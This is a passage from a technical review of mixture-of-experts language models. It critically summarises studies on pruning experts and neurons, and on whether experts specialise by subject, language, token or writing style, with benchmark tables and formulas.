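| MMLU | 85.0 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 63.6 |

SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects, so the pruned models can evidently still do long, complicated coding tasks. The choice of experts was essential. When Lasby and colleagues chose them by frequency instead, Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 1.0 on short programming problems and 0 on SWE-Bench Verified.

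The SWE-Bench results probably understate how often the pruned models break down. If a model didn't produce a valid change to the code, the researchers restarted it, up to 20 times. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do with retries, but it hides many of the loops and malformed outputs that count as 0 in the translation study. Repeated trials of customer-service tasks show a modest loss of reliability. On the telecommunications tasks, the full Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 50.0% in an average attempt and 32.5% in all three attempts. With half its experts, it solved 47.1% and 26.3%.

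Calibrating on a task doesn't always preserve a model's ability to do it. The calibration text for Kimi-K2 included tool calls, but its score on multi-turn tool use fell by more than half after pruning. Cutting 25% of the experts was already enough to lower it to 26.3%. The calibration examples may have contained too few long exchanges, or multi-turn tool use may need more of Kimi-K2's experts than short programming problems do. Qwen3-Coder-480B lost very little on the same test, so tool use doesn't seem inherently incompatible with pruning.

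For someone who only wants a smaller coding model, storing each parameter with fewer bits can be a better first step than pruning experts. Lasby and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-30B-A3B with EvalPlus, a set of short programming problems. The original model scored 81.4. With all its experts stored at 4 bits per parameter, it was a quarter of its original size and scored 80.5. With half its experts at the original 16 bits, it was twice as large as the 4-bit model and scored 78.0. Pruning became useful for shrinking the model below a quarter of its original size. The model scored 77.6 with half its experts at 4 bits, but 28.6 with all its experts at 2 bits, which takes the same space.

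### What the code models lost

The large drops on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, suggest that a coding specialist loses a good deal of its general knowledge. The contrast between coding and general knowledge is clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. With only half its experts, chosen using programming text, it scored 30.2% on LiveCodeBench, the same as the full model, but its MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 49.6%. Guessing would give 25% on MMLU.

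When Lasby and colleagues calibrated REAP on general web text (C4) instead of code, the MMLU score was still only 51.7%. Most of the loss on this test therefore comes from deleting half the experts by this method, whichever of the two texts is used. The calibration text had a larger effect on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage. The full model scored 77.8%, the pruned model calibrated on C4 scored 64.3%, and the one calibrated on code scored 48.1%.

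A different score, which adds up the lengths of each expert's outputs and ignores the gating weights, kept far more general ability in a model of the same size. After calibration on C4, Qwen3-30B-A3B with half its experts scored 76.0% on HellaSwag and averaged 66.7% on eight multiple-choice tests, compared with an average of 72.1% for the full model. So half of the experts can be enough for most of these tests too, if researchers choose them for that purpose. The coding specialist's losses therefore depend on which experts it kept as well as how many.

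Multiple-choice tests measure factual knowledge indirectly, however. A model may recognise the right answer among four options but fail to produce it without them, and a damaged model may know a fact but handle the format badly. Tests that ask for the answer directly would be more informative. Tseng and colleagues' PopQA results can't settle the matter, because even the full model failed almost every question.

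In an anecdote from June 2026, a code-calibrated model could no longer identify Bill Clinton. This fits the MMLU results, but it can't show how many other facts the model had lost or whether the choice of programming text was the cause. To find out, researchers could ask the full model a large set of factual questions and keep those it answers reliably. They could then put those questions to models pruned on code, on general text and at random, counting wrong answers separately from broken output. If the code-calibrated model gave far more wrong answers than the other two, the loss would be due to the choice of experts for code and not just to the amount of pruning.

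## What kept and deleted experts show about specialisation

A pruned model that still writes good code may be relying on experts that it needs for everything. Researchers can check this by comparing the experts that a model uses for different subjects, or by deleting the experts that only one subject uses and seeing which abilities suffer. Dong and colleagues did both with DeepSeek-R1.

### How far subjects share experts

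Researchers ran a model with 256 routed experts per layer on contest mathematics (AIME 2023), science questions (GPQA-Main) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench), and ranked each layer's experts by summed gating weight for each subject. The top 16 experts were largely different across the three subjects. The top 128 overlapped more, though many experts still appeared in only one subject's list. The overlap was greater in the early layers than in the middle and late ones.

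Longer lists overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 16 experts would share one on average, whereas two random sets of 128 would share 64. The small overlap in the top 16 rules out a fixed group of experts that ranks highest in all three subjects, but random lists would barely overlap either.

Comparisons within one subject are more informative. Across four maths contests (AIME 2023, 2024 and 2025, and HMMT 2025), any two top-128 lists shared over 84% of their experts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It also takes few examples to find these experts. For code, five examples identified over 90% of the top 128, and 25 identified 99%. So the router's choices are stable, at least when one model solves similar problems in its own style. These figures can't show whether the stability comes from the subject, the format or the style.

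### Deleting the experts that only one subject uses

Dong and colleagues' deletion test removes the experts that appear in only one subject's top 128. They ran it with two rankings, one by gating weight and one by EASY-EP score. The table gives the scores after each deletion, with the change from the full model in brackets.

| Experts deleted | Ranked by | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
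|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.08 | 70.91 | 63.32 |
| Mathematics only | Gating weight | 67.33 (−9.75) | 69.19 (−1.72) | 65.27 (+1.95) |
| Code only | Gating weight | 78.67 (+1.59) | 71.72 (+0.81) | 55.68 (−7.64) |
| Science only | Gating weight | 79.33 (+2.25) | 59.09 (−11.82) | 61.07 (−2.25) |
| Mathematics only | EASY-EP | 72.67 (−4.41) | 73.17 (+2.26) | 64.22 (+0.90) |
| Code only | EASY-EP | 76.67 (−0.41) | 72.93 (+2.02) | 62.27 (−1.05) |
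| Science only | EASY-EP | 76.00 (−1.08) | 58.23 (−12.68) | 64.97 (+1.65) |

Two of the changes differ from the ones Dong and colleagues published, which are −6.64 for code with gating weight and −3.41 for mathematics with EASY-EP. Each published figure is exactly one point smaller than the gap between the scores they list, so both are probably subtraction errors.

The gating-weight results are stronger evidence of specialisation than the overlaps, because they show that the answers depend on these experts. Each deletion lowered the score in its own subject by 7.6 to 11.8 points and changed scores in the other subjects by at most 2.25 points, so each pair of subjects shows a double dissociation.

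### How much the deletions prove

A fall of 9.75 points on AIME means about three fewer correct answers per attempt. Dong and colleagues say they ran mathematics tests 32 times, and the full model's score fits 32 attempts. The scores after deletion instead fit five attempts, since 67.33% is 101 correct answers out of 150. Even if all the questions were equally uncertain, which would maximise the noise, the difference would have a standard error of about four points. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the 9.75-point fall, though it easily explains the small gains.

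Dong and colleagues don't report how many experts they deleted each time, so the three falls are hard to compare. If the three lists were independent, each subject's list would contain about 32 experts per layer that are in neither of the other lists. The true numbers depend on how the lists overlap and may differ by subject. The fall in science could be the largest partly because that deletion removed the most experts.

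The lack of a comparison with equal numbers of random experts also matters. The three deletions are only partial controls for one another. Removing the code-only or science-only experts left the AIME score intact, but those experts rank outside the top 128 for mathematics, so removing them was likely to be harmless there. A random set would include some experts that all three subjects use heavily. If deleting such a set also lowered the AIME score by ten points, the mathematics-only experts would matter no more to mathematics than average experts do, though they would still be unusual because deleting them spares the other subjects.

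The overlap between calibration and test questions also weakens the science result. GPQA-Diamond makes up 198 of the 448 questions in GPQA-Main, so 25 random calibration examples would include about 11 test questions. Some of the deleted experts might then be specific to those questions. This can't explain the whole fall, because getting all 11 wrong would lower the score by at most 5.6 points, about half the fall.

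The tests differ in format as well as subject. GPQA is multiple choice, LiveCodeBench requires a program, and AIME requires a number that takes a long derivation to find. The science-only experts may include some that help with multiple-choice questions on any subject. Running the same pruned model on medical licensing questions, which are also multiple choice, would help separate the effects of format and subject.

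Repeating the experiment with EASY-EP scores gave much less clear results. Deleting the code-only experts lowered the code score by just 1.05 points, less than some of the changes in unrelated subjects. The 4.41-point loss in mathematics could be noise. Only the science result replicated. Dong and colleagues suggest that the EASY-EP lists overlap more, so each deletion removed fewer experts. That is plausible, but more overlap would weaken the case for specialisation. EASY-EP is the better guide to which experts DeepSeek-R1 needs, and its scores suggest that few experts are important for code alone.

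The model also kept most of each ability. When experts were selected by gating weight, it retained 87% of its AIME score, 88% of its LiveCodeBench score and 83% of its GPQA score, or 74% for GPQA after subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing. Dong and colleagues call these experts critical to their own domain and redundant for the others, but these figures don't support "critical". Testing three subjects also can't show that the mathematics-only experts are redundant for law or French.

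### Tokens, syntax and context

Other researchers doubt that experts divide by subject at all. Dong and colleagues cite the 2024 report on Mixtral, which found that the choice of expert depended mainly on syntax. One reason is that Mixtral has so few experts per layer that each has to handle a wide range of text. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suggest another reason, that Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of one dense network.

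Xue and colleagues' 2024 study of OpenMoE, another early open model, found that the router matched experts to particular tokens, largely regardless of context, and that these pairings formed early in training. Muennighoff and colleagues found a clearer division by subject in OLMoE, where the router sent text from different domains to markedly different experts. They also found that some experts were used more often for certain vocabulary. Subject and vocabulary are hard to separate. Legal text contains more legal words, so an expert that responds only to individual words could still look like a legal expert.

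Context does seem to affect which experts a newer model uses. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave GPT-OSS-20B the word "apple" in everyday text and in code. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, but later layers used increasingly different ones. A six-token phrase in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. This contradicts the OpenMoE finding, which Wang et al. attribute to insufficient training. The two examples are only illustrations, but the pattern makes sense because attention has added more context to the hidden state by the later layers.

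### Routing follows the hidden state

Their main argument is mathematical. A router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so two similar hidden states must get similar scores. For two tokens with hidden states $h_a$ and $h_b$, they prove that

$$\lVert P h_a - P h_b\rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi\rVert\,\lVert \Pi(h_a-h_b)\rVert + \lVert P(I-\Pi)(h_a-h_b)\rVert$$

P is the router's matrix, and Π keeps only the main directions in which hidden states vary. The first term on the right multiplies the distance between the tokens along those directions by the router's greatest sensitivity to them. The second term covers the other directions and is small if the hidden states vary little there. If the tokens are close, both terms are small, so their scores differ little.

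Tokens can get similar router scores even when their hidden states differ. For example, if a router reads only the first of two coordinates, the hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 5) get identical scores despite being far apart. In five models, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while tokens with dissimilar hidden states only sometimes did. Their abstract describes similar hidden states as both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but these results support only "sufficient".

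The geometric account of how the router chooses experts is compatible with specialisation by subject. If hidden states for mathematics and law differ in a direction that affects the router's choice, the two subjects will use different experts. But on this account, the routing reflects distinctions that earlier parts of the model have already made, so it doesn't prove that the experts themselves do different work.

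Work by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick may explain why balancing affects specialisation. They use a simplified model in which each hidden state is the sum of a part that all tokens share and a part that differs. In this model, a balancing loss pushes the router to ignore the shared part, since responding to it would send every token to the same experts. If a small batch of text covers one subject, that subject is part of what its tokens share, so balancing within the batch would discourage routing by subject. This fits the finding in *Demons in the Detail* that experts specialise more with large-batch balancing. GPT-OSS-20B's router does suppress the shared part in its later layers, but two models that balance without an extra loss show no such pattern.

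### Different authors, different experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also tested whether solutions to the same problem use the same experts. They ran three MoE models on solutions that 60 reasoning models had written for 30 problems from HMMT 2025. For each solution, they found the smallest group of experts that handled 80% of the routing, then measured how much these groups overlapped.

The expert groups for different models' solutions to the same problem had an overlap of about 0.6 (1 would mean identical groups), no higher than for one model's solutions to different problems. Two attempts by one model at the same problem overlapped far more. The way a model writes evidently affects routing about as much as the problem it is solving. Calibration used DeepSeek-R1's own solutions, so some of the stable mathematics experts, those in all four contest lists, may respond to how the model writes.

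The result isn't evidence against specialisation by subject, since all the texts were mathematics. When the same researchers compared mathematical web pages with general web text, pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection. They regard this as a simple explanation for the subject differences others have found. They doubt finer claims, such as that a particular problem has its own experts.

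Routing also changes when a model goes from reading to writing. In its late layers, GPT-OSS-20B used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question as to read a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Once it began to answer the question, its choice of experts moved away from those for the Wimbledon passage.

In a small pruning test, researchers kept the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the model's last layers, measuring use on one handwritten paragraph. With up to two layers pruned, the model's prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but it rose substantially on generated answers. Testing only on prompts would have made the 20 experts removed from each layer seem unimportant.

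The effect may be specific to GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers begin with a fixed structure that the late layers could be preparing while the model processes the prompt. The effect was weaker without chat formatting, and ERNIE-4.5, which does not reason before answering, didn't show a comparable one. Still, it fits Dong and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-R1 did worse on mathematics and code when they chose which experts to keep based on the problems alone.

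### A few experts for every subject

A third account holds that a few routed experts receive most of the routing weight in every subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and averaged each expert's routing weight in each domain. They selected experts that ranked among a layer's top k in more than 80% of the domains, where k is the number of experts that run per token, then kept those with the best combinations of high and steady rank. They call this group a standing committee.

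The listed expert committees have two to five members per layer. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, even though the model also has two shared experts for common work. The lowest share listed was 29.7%, for two experts in OLMoE. Across the three models studied, the top-k sets for different domains had an average overlap of about 0.87.

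This result seems to directly contradict Dong and colleagues' finding that the top 16 experts in DeepSeek-R1 were largely different for each subject, but the two studies sampled different tokens. Dong and colleagues added up gating weights over whole problems and solutions, often thousands of tokens long, while Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing at the last token of each question. If every multiple-choice prompt ends in the same words, that token looks much the same in law and chemistry, and in both subjects the model is about to name an option.

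Load balancing also makes it doubtful that the committees dominate on all kinds of text, because it spreads tokens over the experts during training. If use were perfectly even, four of 64 experts would receive 6% of the weight, rather than 70%. The concentration probably depends largely on where in the prompt the researchers measured it.

Other tokens provide some evidence, however. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, question words and common words such as "the" and "in" repeatedly went to the same committee members across subjects, while technical terms went to many different experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee handles reasoning and grammar and that other experts hold specialised knowledge. The claim about grammar is reasonable, but sending the word "suppose" to an expert is weak evidence that the expert does any reasoning.

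They also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and ran the model on MMLU. The table gives the share of each outcome.

| Layer with committee blocked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

The model clearly needs these experts to answer, but the results don't show what they contribute. With the committee blocked in layer 26, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had lost its knowledge but could still choose an option should do no worse than guessing, so the damage must also affect how it answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare blocking the committee with blocking random experts or experts used equally often. Ali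 and colleagues found that deleting a single super expert made the same model collapse, so a committee may matter because it contains a super expert.

A less extreme version of this account has more support. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, compared routing in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on three tasks: recognising emotions in television dialogue, MMLU and school mathematics. Most experts showed little preference for any task, and a minority leaned towards one. Their measure of preference is

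$$S_i(D) = (1 - H_i(D))\,A_i(D)$$

where $A_i(D)$ is how often expert i runs on task D, and $H_i(D)$ is a measure of how uncertain the router is about choosing it. The definition makes high scores the sign of a task expert, yet the paper's discussion treats experts with low scores as the specialised ones. An expert that runs confidently on every task would also score high on all three, so only the differences between tasks say anything about specialisation. The count of specialised experts is therefore less reliable than the broad finding that most are general.

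The researchers then changed the router's scores for the task experts. Multiplying the scores by a factor below one, such as 0.8, reduced Mixtral's accuracy on emotion recognition from 51.4% to 43.1%, and DeepSeek-MoE's from 60.8% to 55.6%. Factors above one, such as 1.2, raised accuracy by about two points on average. Boosting a separate group, which the researchers call driver experts because disturbing their routing had the largest effect on the output, raised accuracy by three points on average. So an expert's preference for a task is different from its influence on the answer.

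### Languages divide by layer

The best-supported division among experts is by language, and it depends on layer depth. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models routed the same passages in English and 12 other languages, so differences in subject can't explain differences in routing. The models sent other languages to quite different experts from English in the first and last layers, but to much more similar ones in the middle layers. This pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. OLMoE, which was trained on English, showed it only for languages it can partly handle, such as French and Chinese.

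The better a model's reading comprehension in a language, the more its middle-layer routing for that language resembled its routing for English. In OLMoE, the correlation between reading-comprehension accuracy and divergence from English was between −0.80 and −0.95 in these layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. All four models have very poor comprehension of Bambara, and their routing for it stayed distinct throughout.

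Bandarkar and colleagues also tested whether the shared experts help. In three of the models, they raised the router's scores for middle-layer experts that English text for a task often activates, then tested the models on that task in other languages. Accuracy rose by 1–2% fairly consistently in more than 15 languages. The same kind of change outside the middle layers made results worse, as did promoting experts that specialise in other languages. This is better evidence than routing statistics alone, because it connects particular experts in particular layers to performance.

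*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same division by layer and finds that languages with little training data depend more on experts of their own. If so, a specialist model pruned with German and Japanese text might keep Spanish but lose Assamese, even with its shared middle layers intact.

Subjects follow roughly the opposite pattern. When Bandarkar and colleagues compared mathematical and medical instructions with general English text, routing differed most in the middle layers, though less than it did between languages. In DeepSeek-R1, subjects also share more experts in the early layers, but they continue to differ in the deep layers. Experts can therefore specialise by language in one layer and by subject in another.

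### One job or many

All these studies start with categories that people chose. Two other studies start with the experts instead and try to describe what each one does. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, conclude that experts do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX or completing the endings of chemical names. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, conclude that each expert handles a collection of unrelated things.

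For every expert in selected layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Herbst and colleagues collected 20 passages in which the expert made its largest contributions, measured by gating weight times output norm. One language model wrote a one-sentence description of the expert, and another used that description to judge which of 20 other passages belonged to the expert. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect and both missed passages and false matches lower the score.

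They also wrote new sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most of them, the expected expert either contributed most to the predicted word or was among the top eight in its layer. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token, so being in the top eight means little more than being chosen by the router. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, below the 87.5% expected if it chose experts at random. The useful evidence comes from the matching sentences where the expected expert contributed most.

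Another of their arguments is weaker than it looks. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words an expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In the late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters. They take this as a sign that experts specialise in narrow jobs rather than broad subjects. But coarse categories hide the differences within them, so finer categories tend to make any two distributions look more different.

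Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features from a large learned list. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They then described each feature and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

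If an expert covered a single topic, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. If they fell at random, they would occupy about 16.6 clusters on average:

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The averages were 11.3 for layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 for layer 15 of OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues treat this as evidence against specialisation by domain. But one cluster is a very strict standard for a domain, since medicine alone could span separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and drugs. Drawing the features evenly from 15 of the 50 clusters would also give an average of about 11.2. An expert's range is therefore much wider than one topic but considerably narrower than all 50 clusters.

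They offer two reasons why unrelated features might share an expert. Features that rarely occur together, such as poetry and tax law, can use the same parameters with little interference. And if small-batch balancing spreads each subject across many experts, each expert handles several subjects.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they looked at different things. Herbst and colleagues described an expert from the passages where its output was largest. Lasy and colleagues looked for anything that predicts the router's choice, however small the expert's output. An expert whose output is large when a LaTeX bracket needs closing and small on ten other kinds of text could produce both results. The descriptions that Lasy and colleagues built from many features predicted routing better than descriptions based on tokens, scoring 0.49 against 0.30 on GPT-OSS-20B,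 but they were still far from complete. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that subject specialisation is clearer among the neurons inside the experts.

If experts bundle unrelated features, pruning for one task will also affect unrelated abilities. Deleting an expert that is useless for mathematics may remove some knowledge of both tax law and poetry, and a test of three other subjects would miss both losses. Keeping an expert for mathematics would also preserve whatever else it handles, which could be one reason why models pruned for one subject keep part of their ability in others.

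### Do experts hold facts?

A few experts have descriptions narrow enough to suggest that they store particular facts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Herbst and colleagues found that expert 12 in layer 44 responds to text about Iran's administrative geography and promotes the names of places. An expert in layer 14 of OLMoE completes rules from role-playing games, for example by expanding the abbreviation "DR" to "Damage Reduction". The researchers compare many experts to memories that recognise a pattern and return what goes with it.

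The evidence so far shows that these experts promote fitting words, but not that they store the facts. Herbst and colleagues measured each expert's direct contribution to the score of the predicted word, without deleting the expert. An earlier layer may have already retrieved the name of the province, which expert 12 then strengthened. Other experts might also supply the name if expert 12 were missing. In the standing-committee study, technical terms went to many different experts depending on the context, so a typical fact may not be stored in any single expert.

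A direct test would be to delete expert 12 and ask the model which province various Iranian counties belong to, then ask the same about counties in other countries. If only the Iranian answers got worse, and deleting other experts from layer 44 had no such effect, the model would need expert 12 for those facts. Even then, the facts might be partly stored elsewhere, with expert 12 needed only to retrieve them.

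## Looking inside experts: capabilities at the level of neurons

If one expert handles both poetry and tax law, researchers can't separate the two by keeping or deleting the whole expert. But each expert is a network of many neurons, which researchers can score and delete individually. Each expert has 768 neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 1,024 in OLMoE.

Individual neurons specialize by subject more clearly than whole experts seem to. Researchers have also found a few neurons whose removal ruins a model's ability to do mathematics, though probably for reasons that have little to do with mathematics.

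### What one neuron contributes

The experts in these models are gated feed-forward networks. Neuron j of expert i has two sets of input weights, $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$, and one column of output weights, $w_{ij}$. For token t, its activation is

$$a_{ij,t} = \mathrm{SiLU}(u_{ij}\cdot h_t)\,(v_{ij}\cdot h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state that enters the expert. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate on the second. The expert's output is the sum of its neurons' output columns, each multiplied by the neuron's activation. The layer then applies the expert's gating weight, so one neuron adds this to the hidden state:

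$$c_{ij,t} = g_{i,t}\,a_{ij,t}\,w_{ij}$$

Suppose the two products with the hidden state are 2 and 3. SiLU turns the 2 into 1.76, and multiplying by 3 gives an activation of 5.28. With a gating weight of 0.25 and an output column of (0.3, 0.4), the neuron contributes about (0.40, 0.53), a vector of length 0.66.

Because these contributions are added together, deleting a neuron removes only its own term from the layer's output. The router still picks the same experts with the same gating weights, so the layer has no substitution or renormalisation error. Later layers may route differently, since the hidden state has changed. Deleting neurons also makes the experts that run narrower, which reduces the arithmetic per token, whereas deleting whole experts does not.

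Zhou and colleagues score neurons with Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling (RAMP), which combines a neuron's contributions over all the tokens of a text sample:

$$R_{ij} = \lVert w_{ij}\rVert\,\sqrt{\sum_{t} (g_{i,t}\,a_{ij,t})^2}$$

A neuron whose contributions on two tokens have lengths 3 and 4 scores 5, the square root of 3² + 4². Apart from the square root, which doesn't affect the ranking, this score is the neuron version of the expert score that worked best for OLMoE in Ali and colleagues' tests.

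### Different subjects, different neurons

Zhou and colleagues applied RAMP to six models and nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of ordinary text and one of multiple-choice questions, while code had only ordinary text. They split the 128 documents in each group into halves and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer for each half. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is 6,144 of the 98,304 neurons in a layer.

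Overlap means the share of one set that also appears in the other, and random sets would overlap by 6.25%. The two halves of one group overlapped by 58–74%, while sets for different groups overlapped by only 15–24%. Overlap was higher within groups than between them in every model, whether the researchers selected 1% of the neurons or 12.5%.

Subjects seem to use different neurons even inside the experts they share, so differences in which experts they use don't fully explain the overlaps. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the neuron sets from two halves of the same group overlapped by 66.1%. They would have overlapped by 37.7% if the halves had agreed only on how many neurons to take from each expert. Sets for different groups overlapped by 16.3%, but would have overlapped by 28.9% if each expert's neurons had kept the same order of importance for every subject. Part of this second gap is sampling noise,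 since even two halves of the same group disagree on a third of the neurons.

Vocabulary explains only a small part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that occurred in every sample. The gap between same-group and different-group overlap was still 74–91% of its original size, so even very common tokens rely on different neurons in different contexts.

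The selection depends on the format of the text as well as its subject. Averaged over the four selection sizes, the selections from two samples with the same subject and format overlapped by 61–67%, but those from a multiple-choice sample and an ordinary sample on the same subject overlapped by 35%.

The high overlap within a group may also come from the particular datasets used. Both halves of the mathematics text come from the same three sources, and one, MetaMathQA, consists largely of rewritten problems from the other two. Versions of the same problem could appear in both halves. Selecting neurons on one mathematics dataset and checking them on an unrelated one would be a stronger test of whether they are tied to mathematics rather than to one dataset.

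### How a mixed expert can have a preference

Expert-level studies disagree about whether routing follows subject, and RAMP offers a way to reconcile them. Zhou and colleagues looked at exclusive neurons, the 28–40% of each selected set that no other group's set included. They then measured how over-represented each subject is within each expert:

$$F_{i,d} = \frac{x_{i,d}/s_i}{m_d/S}$$

Here $x_{i,d}$ is the number of exclusive neurons for group d in expert i, and $s_i$ is the number for all groups in that expert. The corresponding counts for the whole layer are $m_d$ and S. If mathematics accounts for 10% of the exclusive neurons in a layer but 50% of those in one expert (30 of 60), that expert's F for mathematics is 5. The researchers call an expert enriched for a group if F is above 1 by more than chance would explain.

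That expert would be mixed, since half of its exclusive neurons serve other subjects. But if the router sends it more mathematical text than other text, its routing statistics will still show a preference for mathematics. The table shows how far this holds in each model. Its last two columns give the correlation between F and the router's preference for an expert, measured on the other half of the text.

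| Model | Enriched experts per group | Exclusive neurons they hold | Correlation with routing | Correlation adjusted for expert use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 83% | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 83% | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 83% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 83% | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 66% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| OLMoE | 17% | 72% | 0.64 | 0.20 |

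In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a group's enriched experts handled 40% of the routing for that group's own text and 14% for other text. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the difference was small, 27% compared with 23%.

Much of the correlation in the fourth column arises because the RAMP score adds up over tokens. When the router sends an expert a lot of mathematics, the expert's neurons score highly for mathematics partly for that reason. The last column removes this effect by dividing each score by the square root of the number of tokens the expert received. The remaining correlations are all positive but fairly weak. They support the claim that mixed experts can have real preferences, but leave much of the routing pattern unexplained.

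Zhou and colleagues also argue that expert-level statistics hide changes during training. Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's pre-training, the typical correlation between importance rankings was 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for experts. The higher correlation for experts is partly to be expected, because each expert's score adds up a thousand noisy neuron scores. Over all of pre-training, both rankings changed a lot, with average correlations of 0.34 for neurons and 0.43 for experts. Later fine-tuning changed OLMoE's rankings very little.

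### Deleting a subject's neurons

To test whether models need these neurons, Zhou and colleagues zeroed the top 10% for one group at a time. Without the code neurons, all six models scored 0.4% or less on two programming tests. With either set of mathematics neurons zeroed, they scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell from 97.1% to 1.0% on GSM8K after losing the neurons for ordinary mathematical text. When a random 10% of its neurons were zeroed instead, it scored 96.6%.

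These neurons are clearly necessary for their own tasks, but the experiment can't show that they are selective, because the researchers tested each set only on tasks from its own subject. We don't know, for example, whether a model without its mathematics neurons can still write code. It may well not be able to, since at 6.25% selection, 60–72% of each set also ranked highly for another group, and the sets in this test were larger. Zeroing only the neurons exclusive to one group and running every test would be more informative.

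Accuracy can also be a poor guide to a deletion's effects. Deleting Qwen1.5-MoE's neurons for medical multiple choice raised its score on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe, from 14.6% to 46.4%. The full model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. The pruned model mostly answered "yes" or "no", which are more often correct, and it got every question wrong where the correct answer was "maybe".

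### Pruning by neuron

RAMPr uses the same scores for compression and keeps one set of neurons for all subjects. One version adds up a neuron's scores across subjects. The other divides each score by the subject's total in that layer and takes the neuron's highest share, so that subjects with large activations don't dominate. Zhou and colleagues calibrated both on eleven groups of text, adding finance and law to the original nine.

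At 75% retention, the summed version kept 91–98% of the full models' performance. At 50%, it kept 83–88% in four models but only 61% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 66% in GLM-4.7-Flash. Memory use fell by 36–43% at 50% retention. The models processed prompts 27% faster on average but generated text at about the same speed as before.

RAMPr had mixed results against REAP, which prunes whole experts. With 75% of GLM-4.7-Flash kept, the balanced version of RAMPr averaged 71.9 on eleven tests, compared with 69.0 for REAP and 74.7 for the full model. Most of RAMPr's lead over REAP came from knowledge questions in English and Chinese. With half of Qwen3-30B-A3B kept, REAP did much better, scoring 60.8 compared with 52.7 for the summed version of RAMPr and 40.2 for the balanced version.

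Neither result isolates the effect of choosing neurons over experts, because the published REAP models that Zhou and colleagues used were calibrated on different text. The choice of text can greatly affect scores. When they calibrated the summed version on five groups of ordinary text instead of all eleven, the half-size Qwen3-30B-A3B's HumanEval score rose from 0.6% to 63.4%.

### Twelve neurons and a collapse in mathematics

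The most dramatic neuron-level result comes from He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*. They applied Fisher importance, which Ali and colleagues describe for whole experts, to single neurons:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_{u_{ij}} L\rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla_{v_{ij}} L\rVert^2 + \lVert \nabla_{w_{ij}} L\rVert^2\right]$$

L is the prediction loss, d is the length of the hidden state, and the average runs over the calibration samples. The researchers calculated the score for Qwen1.5-MoE on 128 training problems from GSM8K, then zeroed the 12 highest-scoring neurons.

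| Test | Full model | 12 neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.9 | 0.8 |
| MATH | 13.0 | 1.1 |
| Code, average of two tests | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 30.7 | 23.6 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge, average of three tests | 59.8 | 56.7 |

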